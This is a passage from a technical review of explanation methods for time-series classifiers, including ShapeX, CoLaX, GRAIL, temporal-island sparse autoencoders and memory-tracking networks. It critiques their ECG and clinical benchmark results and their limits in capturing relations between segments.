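An optimiser adjusts the mask to hide part of the signal while changing the prediction as little as possible, with a penalty for abrupt changes over time. The finished mask is the saliency map. In the AND model, the mask has to keep both segments. In the OR model, keeping either segment preserves the output, so a mask that keeps as little as possible marks only one, and which one it marks may be random.

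### ShapeX

These three methods score individual measurements. *ShapeX*, from 2025, removes whole stretches that resemble a shapelet, in four steps:

1. It learns a few shapelets from labelled training data. A convolution slides each shapelet along the signal and measures the match at every moment. Training favours shapelets that predict the label, closely match real stretches and differ from one another.
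2. In a new signal, all the moments where the match with a shapelet exceeds a threshold form that shapelet's segment.
3. To remove a segment, it draws a straight line between the values at the segment's two ends, which avoids a sudden step.
4. It estimates each segment's Shapley value from the classifier's outputs, drops the sign and spreads the value evenly over the segment's time points. To save computation, it only combines a segment with others connected to it in time.

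The second step is awkward for heart rhythms because each shapelet has just one segment, however often its shape occurs. All the P waves in a strip could end up in the same segment. ShapeX would then remove them together and could not score each PR interval separately.

The paper also claims that these scores are causal, because removing a segment is an intervention on the classifier's input. It equates the Shapley value with a conditional average treatment effect, the average effect of an intervention in a given context. But it explicitly assumes that a segment's effect does not depend on whether other segments are present. The AND model violates this assumption, because segment 1 has an effect only when segment 2 is present. Segment 1's Shapley value of 1/2 is still an average effect of intervening on the model, but it does not show that the effect depends on segment 2.

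The main tests use the four artificial datasets in which the number or type of motifs determines the class, with 10,000 training signals of 800 time steps each. For each criterion, the motifs are as high as the background in one dataset and higher in the other. A fifth dataset consists of ECG excerpts labelled for atrial fibrillation. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for finding the marked points when the classifier is a transformer. It includes *CoLaX*, a 2026 successor tested on the same data. TimeX++ trains a second network to produce the maps.

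| Method | Motif count, equal height | Motif count, higher | Motif type, equal height | Motif type, higher | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinIT | 0.168 | 0.148 | 0.141 | 0.150 | 0.305 |
| Dynamask | 0.325 | 0.351 | 0.139 | 0.260 | 0.328 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.363 | 0.436 | 0.147 | 0.310 | 0.418 |
| TIMING | 0.364 | 0.446 | 0.188 | 0.402 | – |
| TimeX++ | 0.368 | 0.639 | 0.242 | 0.390 | 0.660 |
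| ShapeX | 0.641 | 0.811 | 0.610 | 0.679 | 0.723 |
| CoLaX | 0.933 | 0.977 | 0.723 | 0.920 | 0.741 |

The two segment methods do far better than the others on the artificial data, but these data suit them because the right answer is always a short recurring shape. Most of ShapeX's advantage seems to come from finding the right stretches. On the ECG data, replacing segments with zeros instead of straight lines lowered its score only from 0.723 to 0.709, while training without the term that matches shapelets to real stretches lowered it to 0.240.

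ShapeX's ECG score also hardly changes with the classifier. It is 0.723 for the transformer, 0.720 for a convolutional network and 0.721 for an LSTM, while Integrated Gradients ranges from 0.418 to 0.504. The paper takes this stability as a sign that the method preserves true causal relationships. The stability could also arise because ShapeX learns its shapelets from the data and labels, without using the classifier, and so selects much the same segments whatever network it is explaining. If two networks relied on different parts of the heartbeat, faithful saliency maps for them should differ.

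The ECG task is also a weak test of relations. Doctors recognise atrial fibrillation by irregular spacing between beats and missing P waves, but the reference regions are QRS complexes. Each excerpt has 360 time steps, and the source database was sampled 360 times a second. At that rate an excerpt lasts one second, which is too short to compare several beats.

Better evidence of faithfulness comes from a test that removed the lowest-scoring points first, run on 112 datasets from the UCR archive. On average, the classifier's performance stayed highest when ShapeX assigned the scores. This suggests that ShapeX is good at identifying points a classifier doesn't need.

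### CoLaX

CoLaX uses the whole recording to decide which stretches become segments, because the same shape can mean different things in different recordings. A spike in a heart signal, for example, may be harmless during exercise but not at rest.

It learns shapelets much as ShapeX does, and adds a transformer that reads the full signal. From this reading it computes a weight $w_k$ between 0 and 1 for each shapelet $k$, and a number $c_t$ between 0 and 1 for how closely moment $t$ fits one of several typical contexts learned in training. These adjust the ordinary match $A_{t,k}$:

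$$A^{\mathrm{ctx}}_{t,k}=w_k\,A_{t,k}\,(1+\alpha c_t)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the influence of the context at each moment. Every continuous stretch where the adjusted match exceeds a threshold becomes a separate segment, so two occurrences of one shape can get different scores. CoLaX then removes segments by replacing them with straight lines, leaves everything outside the candidate segments unchanged, and computes Shapley values from the classifier's outputs.

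Suppose a shape has a match of 0.6 in two recordings, with $\alpha=1$, $c_t=0.5$ and a threshold of 0.5. If its weight is 0.9 in the first recording and 0.3 in the second, the adjusted matches are 0.81 and 0.27, so the shape becomes a segment only in the first. CoLaX then never tests how the classifier responds when the shape is removed from the second recording, so the shape scores zero there even if the classifier relied on it. The weights come from a separate network trained on the labels, and the paper acknowledges that this network may miss features specific to the classifier, including spurious ones. The memory bank of typical contexts is also part of the explainer and does not record what the classifier used.

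Replacing the recording-specific weights with one fixed set lowered the average score on the artificial data from 0.888 to 0.637. This suggests that adapting to each recording helps, but the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. With fixed weights, CoLaX scored only 0.284 on the first dataset, far below the 0.641 of ShapeX, which doesn't use the wider context either. The datasets are also an odd choice for showing that adaptation helps. *CoLaX* describes them as cases where a motif's relevance changes with context, but their creators' description in *ShapeX* includes no trend or regime that changes what a motif means.

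The gains on real data are smaller. On the ECG excerpts, CoLaX had the best area under the precision-recall curve, but ShapeX had higher precision (0.840 against 0.765) and recall (0.696 against 0.674). No method was best on all the UCR datasets. CoLaX took 68 seconds on the first artificial dataset, compared with 58 for ShapeX and 385 for Dynamask.

According to the paper, masking segments can still produce out-of-distribution signals. Replacing a segment with a straight line removes the jumps at its edges, but if the segment contains a QRS complex, the resulting signal lacks that complex.

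### GRAIL

*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem by replacing the old wave with a generated one. For an ECG, it divides a heartbeat into the P wave, the QRS complex, the T wave (the recovery of the ventricles) and the flat background. It describes each region by a few readable features, such as its average level, trend and peak height. To remove a feature, it replaces the feature's value with another, drawn by default from normal recordings. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth random curves, then generates a region that has the chosen features and joins the signal on either side.

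The value of a set $S$ of features is the classifier's average output over many such signals:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[f(x'(S,\omega))\big]$$

Here $f$ is the log-odds of the class, $\omega$ stands for the random draws, and $x'(S,\omega)$ is a signal in which the features in $S$ keep their observed values. A high score for a QRS complex therefore means it raised the log-odds compared with a typical normal QRS complex. This is closer to the comparison a cardiologist makes than a comparison with no QRS complex at all.

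GRAIL divides the credit using Owen values, a version of the Shapley value for players in groups. Owen values average only over orders in which each region's features stay together. With three regions of two features each, this leaves 48 of the 720 orders. The feature scores then add up to region scores. An extra player for each region covers any detail that the features cannot reproduce, so the total is exact.

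Perturbation can also measure the effect of non-temporal inputs, such as age. In the detection of left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle, age had a larger average effect (1.66) than the QRS complex (1.43) and ranked first for 62.5% of the 40 recordings. A heat map over the signal could not have shown this reliance on age. In a separate test on 40 premature ventricular beats, where the abnormality lies mainly in the QRS complex, that region ranked first 31 times.

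Menadjiev and colleagues compared GRAIL with twelve other configurations of attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, Dynamask, KernelSHAP and C-SHAP, on 20 to 100 signals from each of six datasets. They measured how well the regions' attributions correlated with the change in output when each region was removed, once with generated replacements and once with a simpler spliced-in replacement. The table compares GRAIL, using supplied regions, with the best other method in each column.

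| Dataset | GRAIL, generated | Best other, generated | GRAIL, spliced | Best other, spliced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial signals | 0.872 | −0.114 | −0.184 | 0.568 |
| Artificial signals with patient-style data | 0.921 | 0.646 | 0.219 | 0.385 |
| ECG, single beats | 0.828 | 0.662 | 0.374 | 0.517 |
| ECG, hypertrophy | 0.657 | 0.463 | 0.535 | 0.611 |
| Engine sensor | 0.864 | 0.093 | 0.048 | 0.410 |
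| Semiconductor sensor | 0.542 | 0.113 | −0.079 | 0.335 |

GRAIL wins every comparison that uses generated replacements and loses every one that uses spliced replacements. Menadjiev and colleagues write that it still wins on real data with the other methods' kind of replacement, but their own results contradict this. They rightly warn that a method does well when the test removes evidence the same way the method does. This applies equally to GRAIL's wins, because the same kind of generator produced both its attributions and the test. Changing the replacement reversed the order of the methods on the first dataset, so these scores can't show which explanation is more faithful.

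A generated replacement should be the fairer test if it is realistic. Menadjiev and colleagues checked whether held-out values fell within the generator's predicted ranges as often as they should, and found its uncertainty poorly calibrated, particularly on the datasets where GRAIL scored best. The Gaussian process is smooth and uses only the signal next to the gap, so it can't match a new beat to the patient's other beats. Using generated replacements is also slow, at 17.9 seconds per ECG beat. A network trained to imitate the results is about a thousand times faster but considerably less faithful on ECGs (0.556 against 0.872).

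GRAIL's ECG tests also use single heartbeats, so they don't compare one beat with another. Each generated region lasts as long as the original, which leaves the distance between the P wave and the QRS complex largely fixed. GRAIL could show that a P wave has an unusual height, but it has no player for a PR interval that has lengthened since the previous beat.

### Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders

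Meaningful units can also come from a network's own hidden features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's internal activity from a few active features at a time. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* applies sparse autoencoders to trained models that take the first 48 hours of data from an intensive-care stay as input. The method does not change these models, so the explanation is still post-hoc.

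The autoencoder learns 1,280 features for all patients. Each combines a few of the 130 or so clinical variables and can be active in up to four periods, which the paper calls islands. An island has a centre $\mu$, a width $\sigma$ and a smooth edge:

$$g(t)=\exp\left(-\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The centres and widths vary from patient to patient. After the features are learned, a separate selector picks the islands that best reproduce the model's output and whose removal changes it. A language model then names the features from examples. One feature, "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria", combines rising urea and creatinine in the blood with falling urine output. Clinicians rated a sample of the names as mostly accurate.

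The table compares the method with older ones on predicting death in hospital, using 46,140 intensive-care episodes from the MIMIC-IV database. The score summarises how much the prediction changed when the highest-scoring measurements, from the top 10% to the top 50%, were replaced with the same patient's value for that variable at the nearest time. A higher score is better. Each row is a different trained model.

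| Model explained | Temporal islands | Integrated Gradients | Dynamask | WinIT | FIT | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete transformer | 0.102 | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.036 | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| Same, with pretraining | 0.109 | 0.066 | 0.054 | 0.028 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| HyMaTE | 0.120 | 0.045 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| BAT | 0.085 | 0.037 | 0.011 | 0.028 | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| STraTS | 0.016 | 0.093 | 0.204 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.009 |

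Temporal islands beat the other methods in this table on four of the five models. The result for STraTS may be poor because its hidden activity mixes the variables too much for the autoencoder to separate them. The low scores for FIT and WinIT are less informative. Both methods need regular measurements and a trained generator, but hospital records are sparse and irregular, so the researchers used versions that remove measurements instead. These versions did better than the other adaptations they tried, but they don't replace the measurements with realistic values, which was the point of FIT.

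The ranking again depends on what replaces the removed values. When the researchers replaced them with each variable's median instead, and averaged the results over three prediction tasks and two databases, Integrated Gradients beat temporal islands on four of the five models. On the discrete transformer, for example, Integrated Gradients scored 0.100 and temporal islands scored 0.092. The researchers had also chosen the median as the baseline for Integrated Gradients, so this test favoured that method, much as GRAIL's generated replacements favour GRAIL.

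Removing the temporal islands had minimal effect on the faithfulness score but made the features much harder to read, whereas removing the restriction to a few variables per feature lowered the score by 58–75%. The islands are therefore a useful summary for a clinician, but these experiments are not strong evidence that the models process the data in such islands.

### Lists of segments and relations between them

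ShapeX and CoLaX list segments with scores but drop the sign, so a reader can't tell whether a segment supported the diagnosis or counted against it. GRAIL gives signed scores to named waves and can also show that a QRS complex mattered because of its height. But height is a property of a single segment, and like the other two methods, GRAIL lists segments separately.

The temporal islands come closest to showing a relation, because a feature such as kidney injury connects several measurements, but it relates variables rather than earlier and later segments. Two islands of one feature show that a pattern was present at hour 5 and again at hour 30, but they don't show whether the model compared the two or used their order. The autoencoder also adds up evidence from a feature's variables, so a single variable can sometimes activate the feature. A feature for normal temperature also includes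 an antibiotic and a type of white blood cell, but patients have so few measurements of either that the feature effectively tracks temperature. A feature for severe acidosis includes a type of insulin, perhaps only because diabetic patients often have both.

Realistic replacements can still correct a serious error in ordinary maps. One example is the classifier that outputs 1 when two PR intervals match, applied to a trace where both are 220 ms. With a fixed baseline of two 180 ms intervals, the Shapley value of each interval was zero. If a generator instead replaces a missing interval with 180 or 220 ms, each half the time, the average output is 1/2 with both intervals missing, 1/2 with one missing, and 1 with neither missing. Each interval now gets a Shapley value of 1/4, so the map is no longer blank.

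The map still doesn't show that the classifier compared the intervals. A classifier that adds half a point for every 220 ms interval has average outputs of 1/2, 3/4 and 1, and its map also gives each interval 1/4. The difference appears only in a score for the pair, which is 1/2 for the classifier that compares the intervals and 0 for the one that adds points.

These pair scores need not require extra runs of the classifier, because the exact Shapley formula in CoLaX already uses the output for every combination of segments, including the four needed for a pair score. Neither *CoLaX* nor *GRAIL* reports such scores. For heart block, the generator would also have to move waves in time to produce a realistic strip with a shorter PR interval and every other interval unchanged.

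## Memory-based explanation and how it works

In memory-based explanation, the classifier keeps a record of what it used, whereas post-hoc methods infer this, mostly by altering the classifier's input or taking gradients of its output. *Explainable Inference on Sequential Data via Memory-Tracking* (La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi, 2020) describes a network that writes each step of a sequence to a table and reads from the table when it makes a prediction. A log of the writes and reads shows which earlier steps the network retrieved.

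### The argument for tracking memory

La Rosa and colleagues start by objecting, like Mekonnen, that LIME and SHAP treat features as independent. But the output of a sequence network depends on what it stored at earlier steps. In a blog post of the same title, La Rosa (2020) adds that some explanation methods deliberately ignore dependencies because higher-order relations take too much computation.

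La Rosa and colleagues use the example of the Story Cloze Test, in which a model reads a story of four sentences, called premises, and chooses between two endings. When they applied LIME to their network, it highlighted words in the endings and gave words in the premises weights close to zero. Changing an ending does change the choice, but they wanted to know which part of the story led to it. LIME also took about 15 minutes per story, compared with a few seconds for memory tracking.

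This comparison is a little unfair to post-hoc methods, since one could remove whole premises and leave the endings alone. In the doctoral thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, La Rosa (2024) objects that it is hard to produce thousands of altered stories that still make sense. But four premises have only 16 combinations, few enough to compute exact Shapley values. The better argument for memory is that those four scores would still not show which premise the network used at each point in the ending.

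### How the network writes and reads

The network is a simplified Differentiable Neural Computer, a 2016 design that adds a memory table to a neural network. Its controller, usually an LSTM, takes one item $x_t$ at a time and produces a state $h_t$. This state determines how the network uses the table, whose rows are the slots $m_1,\dots,m_N$.

To write, it multiplies a gate $g_t$, between 0 and 1, by a list of allocation weights $a_t$. The gate controls how much to write, and the allocation weights control where. If $u$ is the usage of each slot and $\phi$ lists the slots from least to most used, the weights are

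$$a_t[\phi[j]]=(1-u[\phi[j]])\prod_{i=1}^{j-1}u[\phi[i]]$$

If the first of three slots is full and the other two are empty, the second slot gets a weight of 1 and the first and third get 0. Each new item therefore goes to an empty slot until none are left.

To read, the network computes a key $k_t$ and compares it with every slot by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The read weights $w_{t,i}$ and the read vector $r_t$ are

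$$w_{t,i}=\frac{e^{\beta_t\cos(k_t,m_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta_t\cos(k_t,m_j)}},\qquad r_t=\sum_i w_{t,i}\,m_i$$

The read strength $\beta_t$ determines how sharply the weights favour the best match. If three slots have similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and the strength is 5, the read weights are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The output layer then combines the read vector with the controller's state:

$$y_t=W_h h_t+W_r r_t$$

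The network could learn to ignore the memory and rely on $h_t$ alone. To discourage this, La Rosa and colleagues apply dropout during training, which zeroes a random fifth of the values the controller passes to the output layer.

They made three other changes to the original design, which they explain most fully in *A Discussion about Explainable Inference on Sequential Data via Memory-Tracking* (La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi, 2021). First, the simplified version avoids overwriting slots. The original can update a slot that already holds similar content, so one slot may mix several steps. Second, the simplified version doesn't feed each read vector back into the controller at the next step, which in the original mixes earlier reads into later states. Third, it removes temporal linkage, a mechanism that tracks the order of writes and lets the network read slots in that order. Temporal linkage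 slowed training and lowered performance in their tests. Without it, reads depend on the content of the slots, and the network can use order only if the controller's states encode it.

### From reads to an explanation

During the input, the explanation module links each step to the slots with above-average write weights, usually one or a few. During the prediction, it records the $N_c$ slots with the highest read weights at each step. Matching these two records gives the memory trace, which shows which segments the network wrote to which slots and which slots it read later. The module then ranks the segments by their number of reads.

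La Rosa's blog post gives an example with four premises of three, two, one and two words, which the network stores in slots 1 to 8. While processing the chosen ending, the network reads slots 2, 3, 5, 1, 5 and 7. Premise 1 therefore gets three reads (slots 1, 2 and 3), premise 2 gets two (slot 5 twice), premise 3 gets none and premise 4 gets one (slot 7).

Ranking premises by total reads favours longer ones. Premises 1 and 2 both average one read per word, so premise 1 ranks first only because it has more words.

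The same example works with heartbeats as the stored items. Suppose an ECG has eight conducted beats, with dropped beats after beats 3, 5 and 6, and the network writes each conducted beat to the slot with its number. It then processes six more beats and bases the diagnosis on its outputs at those six steps. At each step it reads one slot most strongly:

| Current beat | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
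|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot with the highest read weight | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 7 |

The dropped beats divide the first eight beats into four runs: beats 1 to 3, beats 4 and 5, beat 6 alone, and beats 7 and 8. The runs get three, two, zero and one reads, the same numbers as the premises.

The table shows that the network read beat 2 at beat 9 and beat 5 at beat 13. Adding up the reads for each run discards these pairs and leaves one score per run, which amounts to a coarse saliency map. It has the same weakness as other saliency maps when two segments matter jointly. La Rosa and colleagues present their explanations this way, as a percentage of reads for each premise, although their log contains the pairs.

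### Why the trace suits temporal dependencies

The equations show why the log consists of pairs. Substituting the read vector into the output equation gives

$$y_t=W_h h_t+\sum_i w_{t,i}\,W_r m_i$$

Each term in the sum corresponds to one reading step $t$ and one slot $i$. The read weight depends on both because it measures how well the item stored in slot $i$ matches the network's query at step $t$. A stored beat can therefore have a large effect at one later beat and almost none at another, and the trace shows this difference.

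Traces of memory reads could distinguish the two four-segment models that produced identical saliency maps, $F=\tfrac12(x_1x_2+x_3x_4)$ and $G=\tfrac12(x_1x_3+x_2x_4)$. A memory network could compute $F$ by reading slot 1 at segment 2 and slot 3 at segment 4, and adding the two outputs. To compute $G$, it could read slot 1 at segment 3 and slot 2 at segment 4. The traces would show which segments each network had paired.

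However, a trace does not show what the network compared. If the network read beat 1 at beat 3, it may have compared the PR intervals, the widths of the QRS complexes or the heights of the P waves. The log entry would be the same in each case, although these comparisons would have quite different medical meanings.

The trace also misses comparisons made inside the controller. After processing three beats, an LSTM may already encode in $h_t$ that the PR interval is lengthening, and the trace won't show that comparison. This is likely to happen when the network compares two stored beats. In the output equation, two slots read at the same step contribute separate terms to a sum, and they affect each other only because the read weights must add up to 1. The network therefore mostly has to use the controller to compare them.

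When a classifier gives one diagnosis at the end of a recording, only pairs that include the last step matter. The simplified network doesn't feed read vectors back into the controller, so reads at earlier steps cannot affect the last output. The original design does feed them back, which allows chains of reads in which beat 3 reads beat 1 and the final step uses the result. But a slot may then contain information from earlier reads as well as from its own beat. La Rosa and colleagues removed the feedback because this makes the link from slots to segments less clear.

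Order is easier to recover because the log records when the network wrote each slot. In the proposed test with shapes A and B, the trace could show that the network read A when B arrived. But a control network that only checks whether both shapes are present might make the same read. The trace therefore shows the order of the shapes in the recording, but not whether the classification depended on that order.

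### The maze experiment

La Rosa and colleagues first tested memory tracking on a task with a known answer, the T-maze, in which a simulated agent walks along a corridor and must turn north or south at the end. Their corridor had 25 steps, each showing one of two symbols, and the starting position indicated which step had the correct symbol. If the starting position indicated step 2 and step 2 showed "north", turning north earned a reward of 4, while turning south brought a penalty of 0.1.

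This is a temporal dependency, since the same symbol at step 2 is decisive in one maze and irrelevant in another, depending on the start. The network had 50 memory slots, with one head for reading them and one for writing to them. La Rosa and colleagues trained it ten times on 1,500 episodes each, and on average it learned to collect the full reward consistently.

They then checked whether the relevant corridor step was among the two slots the agent read most at the junction. They allowed two slots because the agent might also need the starting position. The relevant step was among them most of the time, and at least 60% of the time even in the worst runs. Two slots chosen at random from the 25 or so in use would include it only about 8% of the time. This percentage also rose with the reward during training, which suggests that the agent got better at the task as it learned to retrieve the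 right symbol.

The misses have two likely causes. The agent sometimes seems to have relied on the controller and ignored the memory. In his thesis, La Rosa also points out that an LSTM carries information from one step to the next, so neighbouring slots can have similar contents. A read of the slot for step 13 may then retrieve the symbol from step 12. The test also checked only for the relevant symbol, not for the starting position that gave the symbol its meaning, so a perfect score was possible even if the trace did not show how the two were related.

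### The story experiment

For the Story Cloze Test, the network had 512 memory slots and four read heads. It chose the right ending for 72.1% of the test stories, the same as a published LSTM baseline, but did worse than the baseline on development data (71.3% against 77.1%). Setting the controller's direct contribution to zero lowered the network's accuracy only to 68.8%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the memory contained most of the information the network needed.

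La Rosa and colleagues then gave the network one premise at a time in place of the full story. If the most-read premise was really the basis for the choice, the network should usually choose the same ending with that premise alone. The table shows how often it did, averaged over ten runs:

| Premise given alone | Training stories | Development stories | Test stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-read | 66.0% | 73.3% | 63.8% |
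| Random | 57.5% | 60.0% | 55.6% |
| Least-read | 51.3% | 53.3% | 53.6% |

The ranking contains some information, since the most-read premise did best in every column. But on the test stories, it reproduced the network's choice of ending in only 64% of cases, about eight percentage points more than a random premise. La Rosa and colleagues call the most-read premises "prime implicants", a term from logic for a minimal set of facts that guarantees a conclusion, but these premises are far from guaranteeing the network's choice.

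The results also depend on $N_c$, the number of slots the module records at each reading step. These are the figures for development stories:

| Slots recorded per step | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | All above the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-read premise | 75.6% | 75.6% | 73.3% | 71.1% | 40.0% |
| Least-read premise | 60.0% | 60.0% | 53.3% | 40.0% | 48.9% |

With only a few slots, the reads often cover just one or two premises, so the choice of the least-read premise is almost random. With many slots, weak reads count as much as strong ones, and in the last column the least-read premise does better than the most-read one. Users therefore have to tune $N_c$ or choose it from knowledge of the task. Every percentage in this table is a multiple of 1/45 after rounding, so the comparison may use as few as 45 stories.

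Two control tests checked whether the rankings depend on what the network has learned. In an untrained network, the most-read and least-read premises did about equally well (56.0% and 55.4%), as expected. In a network trained on shuffled labels, the most-read premises did worse than the least-read (51.8% and 62.8%). La Rosa and colleagues suggest that this network learned to choose the ending least similar to what it had read. The reversal also means that the most-read premise is not always the one that best supports the decision.

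The Story Cloze Test is a weaker test of relations than the maze because a network can do well on it without combining premises. La Rosa and colleagues note that earlier researchers reached good accuracy with only one premise per story.

### An edited story

*A Discussion about Explainable Inference on Sequential Data via Memory-Tracking* goes further with a single story, in which a woman meets a man in an online game. Premise 2 introduces him, in premise 3 they talk every day and fall in love, and in premise 4 they meet in person and get on well. The four premises received 4%, 21%, 36% and 39% of the reads. La Rosa and colleagues then edited the story and recorded the probability of the happy ending:

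| Edit | Probability of the happy ending |
|---|---|
| None | 88.95% |
| Premise 2: she plays another game | 88.95% |
| Premise 3: they never talk again | 77.68% |
| Premise 4: they never meet | 60.65% |
| Premises 3 and 4 together | 36.98% |

The network changed its choice only when the two most-read premises were both edited. Premise 2 received a fifth of the reads, but editing it did not change the choice.

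In this example, the trace identified which premises were worth editing, and the edits then showed how those premises worked together. The second difference for premises 3 and 4 is $88.95-77.68-60.65+36.98$, or about −12 percentage points, so the premises partly duplicate each other, as in the OR model. The read percentages of 36% and 39% do not show this, because they would look the same if the network needed both premises or simply added them up.

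### External memory and internal state

La Rosa and colleagues think one could not track the memory of an ordinary LSTM in the same way, because an LSTM merges each step into a single cell state. One could save its past states and find those most similar to the last one, but the LSTM does not do this search, so the result would have no clear connection to its prediction.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory in Deep Time-Series Models*, a survey of the field, describe both kinds of network with the same three equations:

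$$M_t=\mathcal W(M_{t-1},o_t,Q),\qquad r_t=\mathcal R(M_t,o_t,Q),\qquad \hat y_t=\mathcal P(o_t,r_t,Q)$$

Here $o_t$ is the current input, such as the latest window of a signal, and $Q$ is an optional description of the task. The function $\mathcal W$ writes to the memory $M_t$, $\mathcal R$ reads from it, and $\mathcal P$ makes the prediction from the input and what $\mathcal R$ returns.

In an internal state, $M_t$ is a single fixed-size vector $h_t$, and every write changes it. Reading returns the whole vector, so $r_t = h_t$. In a slot memory, $M_t$ is a table of separate entries, and $\mathcal R$ gives each entry a read weight. The survey attributes the auditability of slot memories to these weights, which show how strongly the current input draws on each entry.

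Compressing a time series into a fixed vector can also lose information that an explanation needs. The survey cites TS-Haystack, a benchmark that hides short events in long sensor recordings. On this benchmark, compressed representations good enough for classification could still lose the local detail needed to find a particular event.

The survey uses "external memory" broadly, for any store outside the network's learned parameters. Only some of these stores could provide a trace of relations within one recording:

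| Type of store | What an entry contains | What a read points to |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer context | one time step or patch of the current input | part of the same recording |
| Slots written during the input | the controller's state at one step | part of the same recording, through the write log |
| Learned patterns | a typical pattern fixed in training | a type of signal, with no date |
| Retrieval archive | a past case or a compressed version of it | usually another recording |

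For heart block, the first two are the relevant ones because the diagnosis depends on the same patient's earlier beats. A match with a typical pattern could support a diagnosis, but it would not show which beats the network had compared with each other.

Memory tracking depends on the second type, which is rare in work on time series. In the work they surveyed, Nguyen and colleagues found no networks on standard time-series benchmarks whose controller decides what to write and where. Most models fill their stores during training and only read from them afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues also note that existing evaluations mostly measure accuracy on the final task, not the memory operations.

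### A memory that keeps no record of segments

The word "memory" in a model's description therefore does not mean that it can provide a trace. Pham and Tran (2026), in *EEG-Titans*, present a network with a "neural memory" that predicts epileptic seizures from EEG. It first converts the signal into a sequence of tokens, vectors that each describe a short stretch. One branch then applies attention to recent tokens, while the memory branch keeps a state for the longer term. For one feature of that state, the update is

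$$h_t=a\,h_{t-1}+(1-a)\,K(x_t)$$

The function $K$ transforms the current token $x_t$, and $a$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the network learns for each feature. Applying the update repeatedly gives

$$h_t=a^t h_0+(1-a)\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}a^k K(x_{t-k})$$

A token from $k$ steps back has a weight of $(1-a)a^k$. For $a=0.99$, the newest token has a weight of 0.01 and a token from 100 steps back has a weight of $0.01\times0.99^{100}$, or about 0.004. This is almost the highest weight such a token can have, because $(1-a)a^{100}$ reaches its maximum at $a=100/101$. A larger $a$ makes the state fade more slowly but also gives each new token less weight.

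After training, $a$ is constant, so a token that contains an epileptic spike has the same weight after 100 steps as one that contains a muscle artefact. The content affects $K(x)$, which may be larger for a spike, but not the weight. One could list the weights of all earlier tokens exactly, but the list would be the same for every patient and recording, so it would not show what the network had selected in a particular recording.

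A slot memory weights each slot by its similarity to the current key, regardless of the slot's age. Suppose it has 100 slots, the one written 100 steps ago has a similarity of 0.9 to the current key, and the other 99 have a similarity of 0.1. With a read strength of 5, the old slot gets a read weight of about 0.36, a hundred times the weight in EEG-Titans. With a different key, the same slot could get almost no weight.

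EEG-Titans has one quantity that varies with the signal, a gate that mixes the two branches at each step. The gate could show when the network relied more on long-term context, but not which part of that context it used.

The memory can still be useful for prediction. Pham and Tran tested the network on 18 patients in the CHB-MIT database of EEG recordings from children and teenagers, training on earlier seizures and testing on later ones. It recognised 99.46% of the segments recorded between 35 and 5 minutes before a seizure, with 0.371 false alarms an hour. Replacing the combined branches with attention alone gave 98.41% and 0.522 false alarms an hour, and an LSTM gave 98.70% and 0.395. The improvement over the LSTM is small, and Pham and Tran acknowledge that they did not compare networks with equal numbers of parameters.

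### Evidence from ECG, EEG and sleep recordings

La Rosa and colleagues tested memory tracking on mazes and short stories, not physiological signals. No one seems to have published a test of a memory trace as an explanation for an ECG, EEG or sleep classifier, although such a test may exist. Researchers have built memory networks for ECG and EEG, but mainly to improve accuracy.

*EEG Data Analysis with Stacked Differentiable Neural Computers*, by Ming, Pelusi and colleagues, describes the network closest in design. It stacks two Differentiable Neural Computers and processes EEG as a series of maps of activity across the scalp. One of its tasks was to estimate how many letters a person was holding in memory from 3.5 seconds of EEG, divided into seven pieces. Ming and colleagues report the highest average accuracy on this dataset. They also studied the trained network by giving it an image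 of white noise, which can show how the network works in general but does not explain its decision about a particular recording. A clean trace would be hard to get because the network feeds information from the memory back into the controller, as the original design does.

*Neural Memory Networks for Seizure Type Classification* (2019) uses an external memory so that the network doesn't have to fit all useful past information into an LSTM's state. The same limitation motivates memory tracking, but the paper aims to improve classification. The memory is also meant to capture relationships across the whole EEG dataset, so a read may trace back to another recording instead of an earlier moment in the same one.

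*Pacing Electrocardiogram Detection With Memory-Based Autoencoder and Metric Learning* describes a network with a memory of size 300 that detects pacemaker rhythms in patients' ECGs. The best version reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 91.8%, about four percentage points higher than a version without the memory. According to the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, memory-based autoencoders typically store patterns learned in training. If this network does too, a memory read would identify a typical paced signal rather than an earlier heartbeat.

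Work on patient records comes a little closer to explanation. *Explicit-Blurred Memory Network for Analyzing Patient Electronic Health Records* (2019) describes its network as more interpretable when the network uses its explicit memories more. But the paper leaves the question of how to present these interpretations to users for future work, and its data are health records, not continuous signals.

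Applying memory tracking to medical signals would raise some practical problems. In his thesis, La Rosa found that the network took more than twice as long to train as the LSTM alone and worked best when it updated its parameters after every example. The network also needs one memory slot per item to avoid overwriting, so an eight-hour night divided into 30-second epochs would require 960 slots. When the memory is full, the network reuses the least-used slots, which are those from the beginning of the sequence. In sleep staging, it could overwrite the record of the spindle that explains a later quiet epoch.

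The mixing of neighbouring steps, which La Rosa calls input dispersion, could be a more serious problem. La Rosa reports that when the module scored single words, the highest scores sometimes went to later items, such as the punctuation at the end of a sentence. In an ECG, the equivalent would be a read that points to the flat line after a QRS complex because the LSTM's state there still contains information about the complex. Scoring whole heartbeats should reduce this error, but a beat's slot could still contain information about earlier beats.

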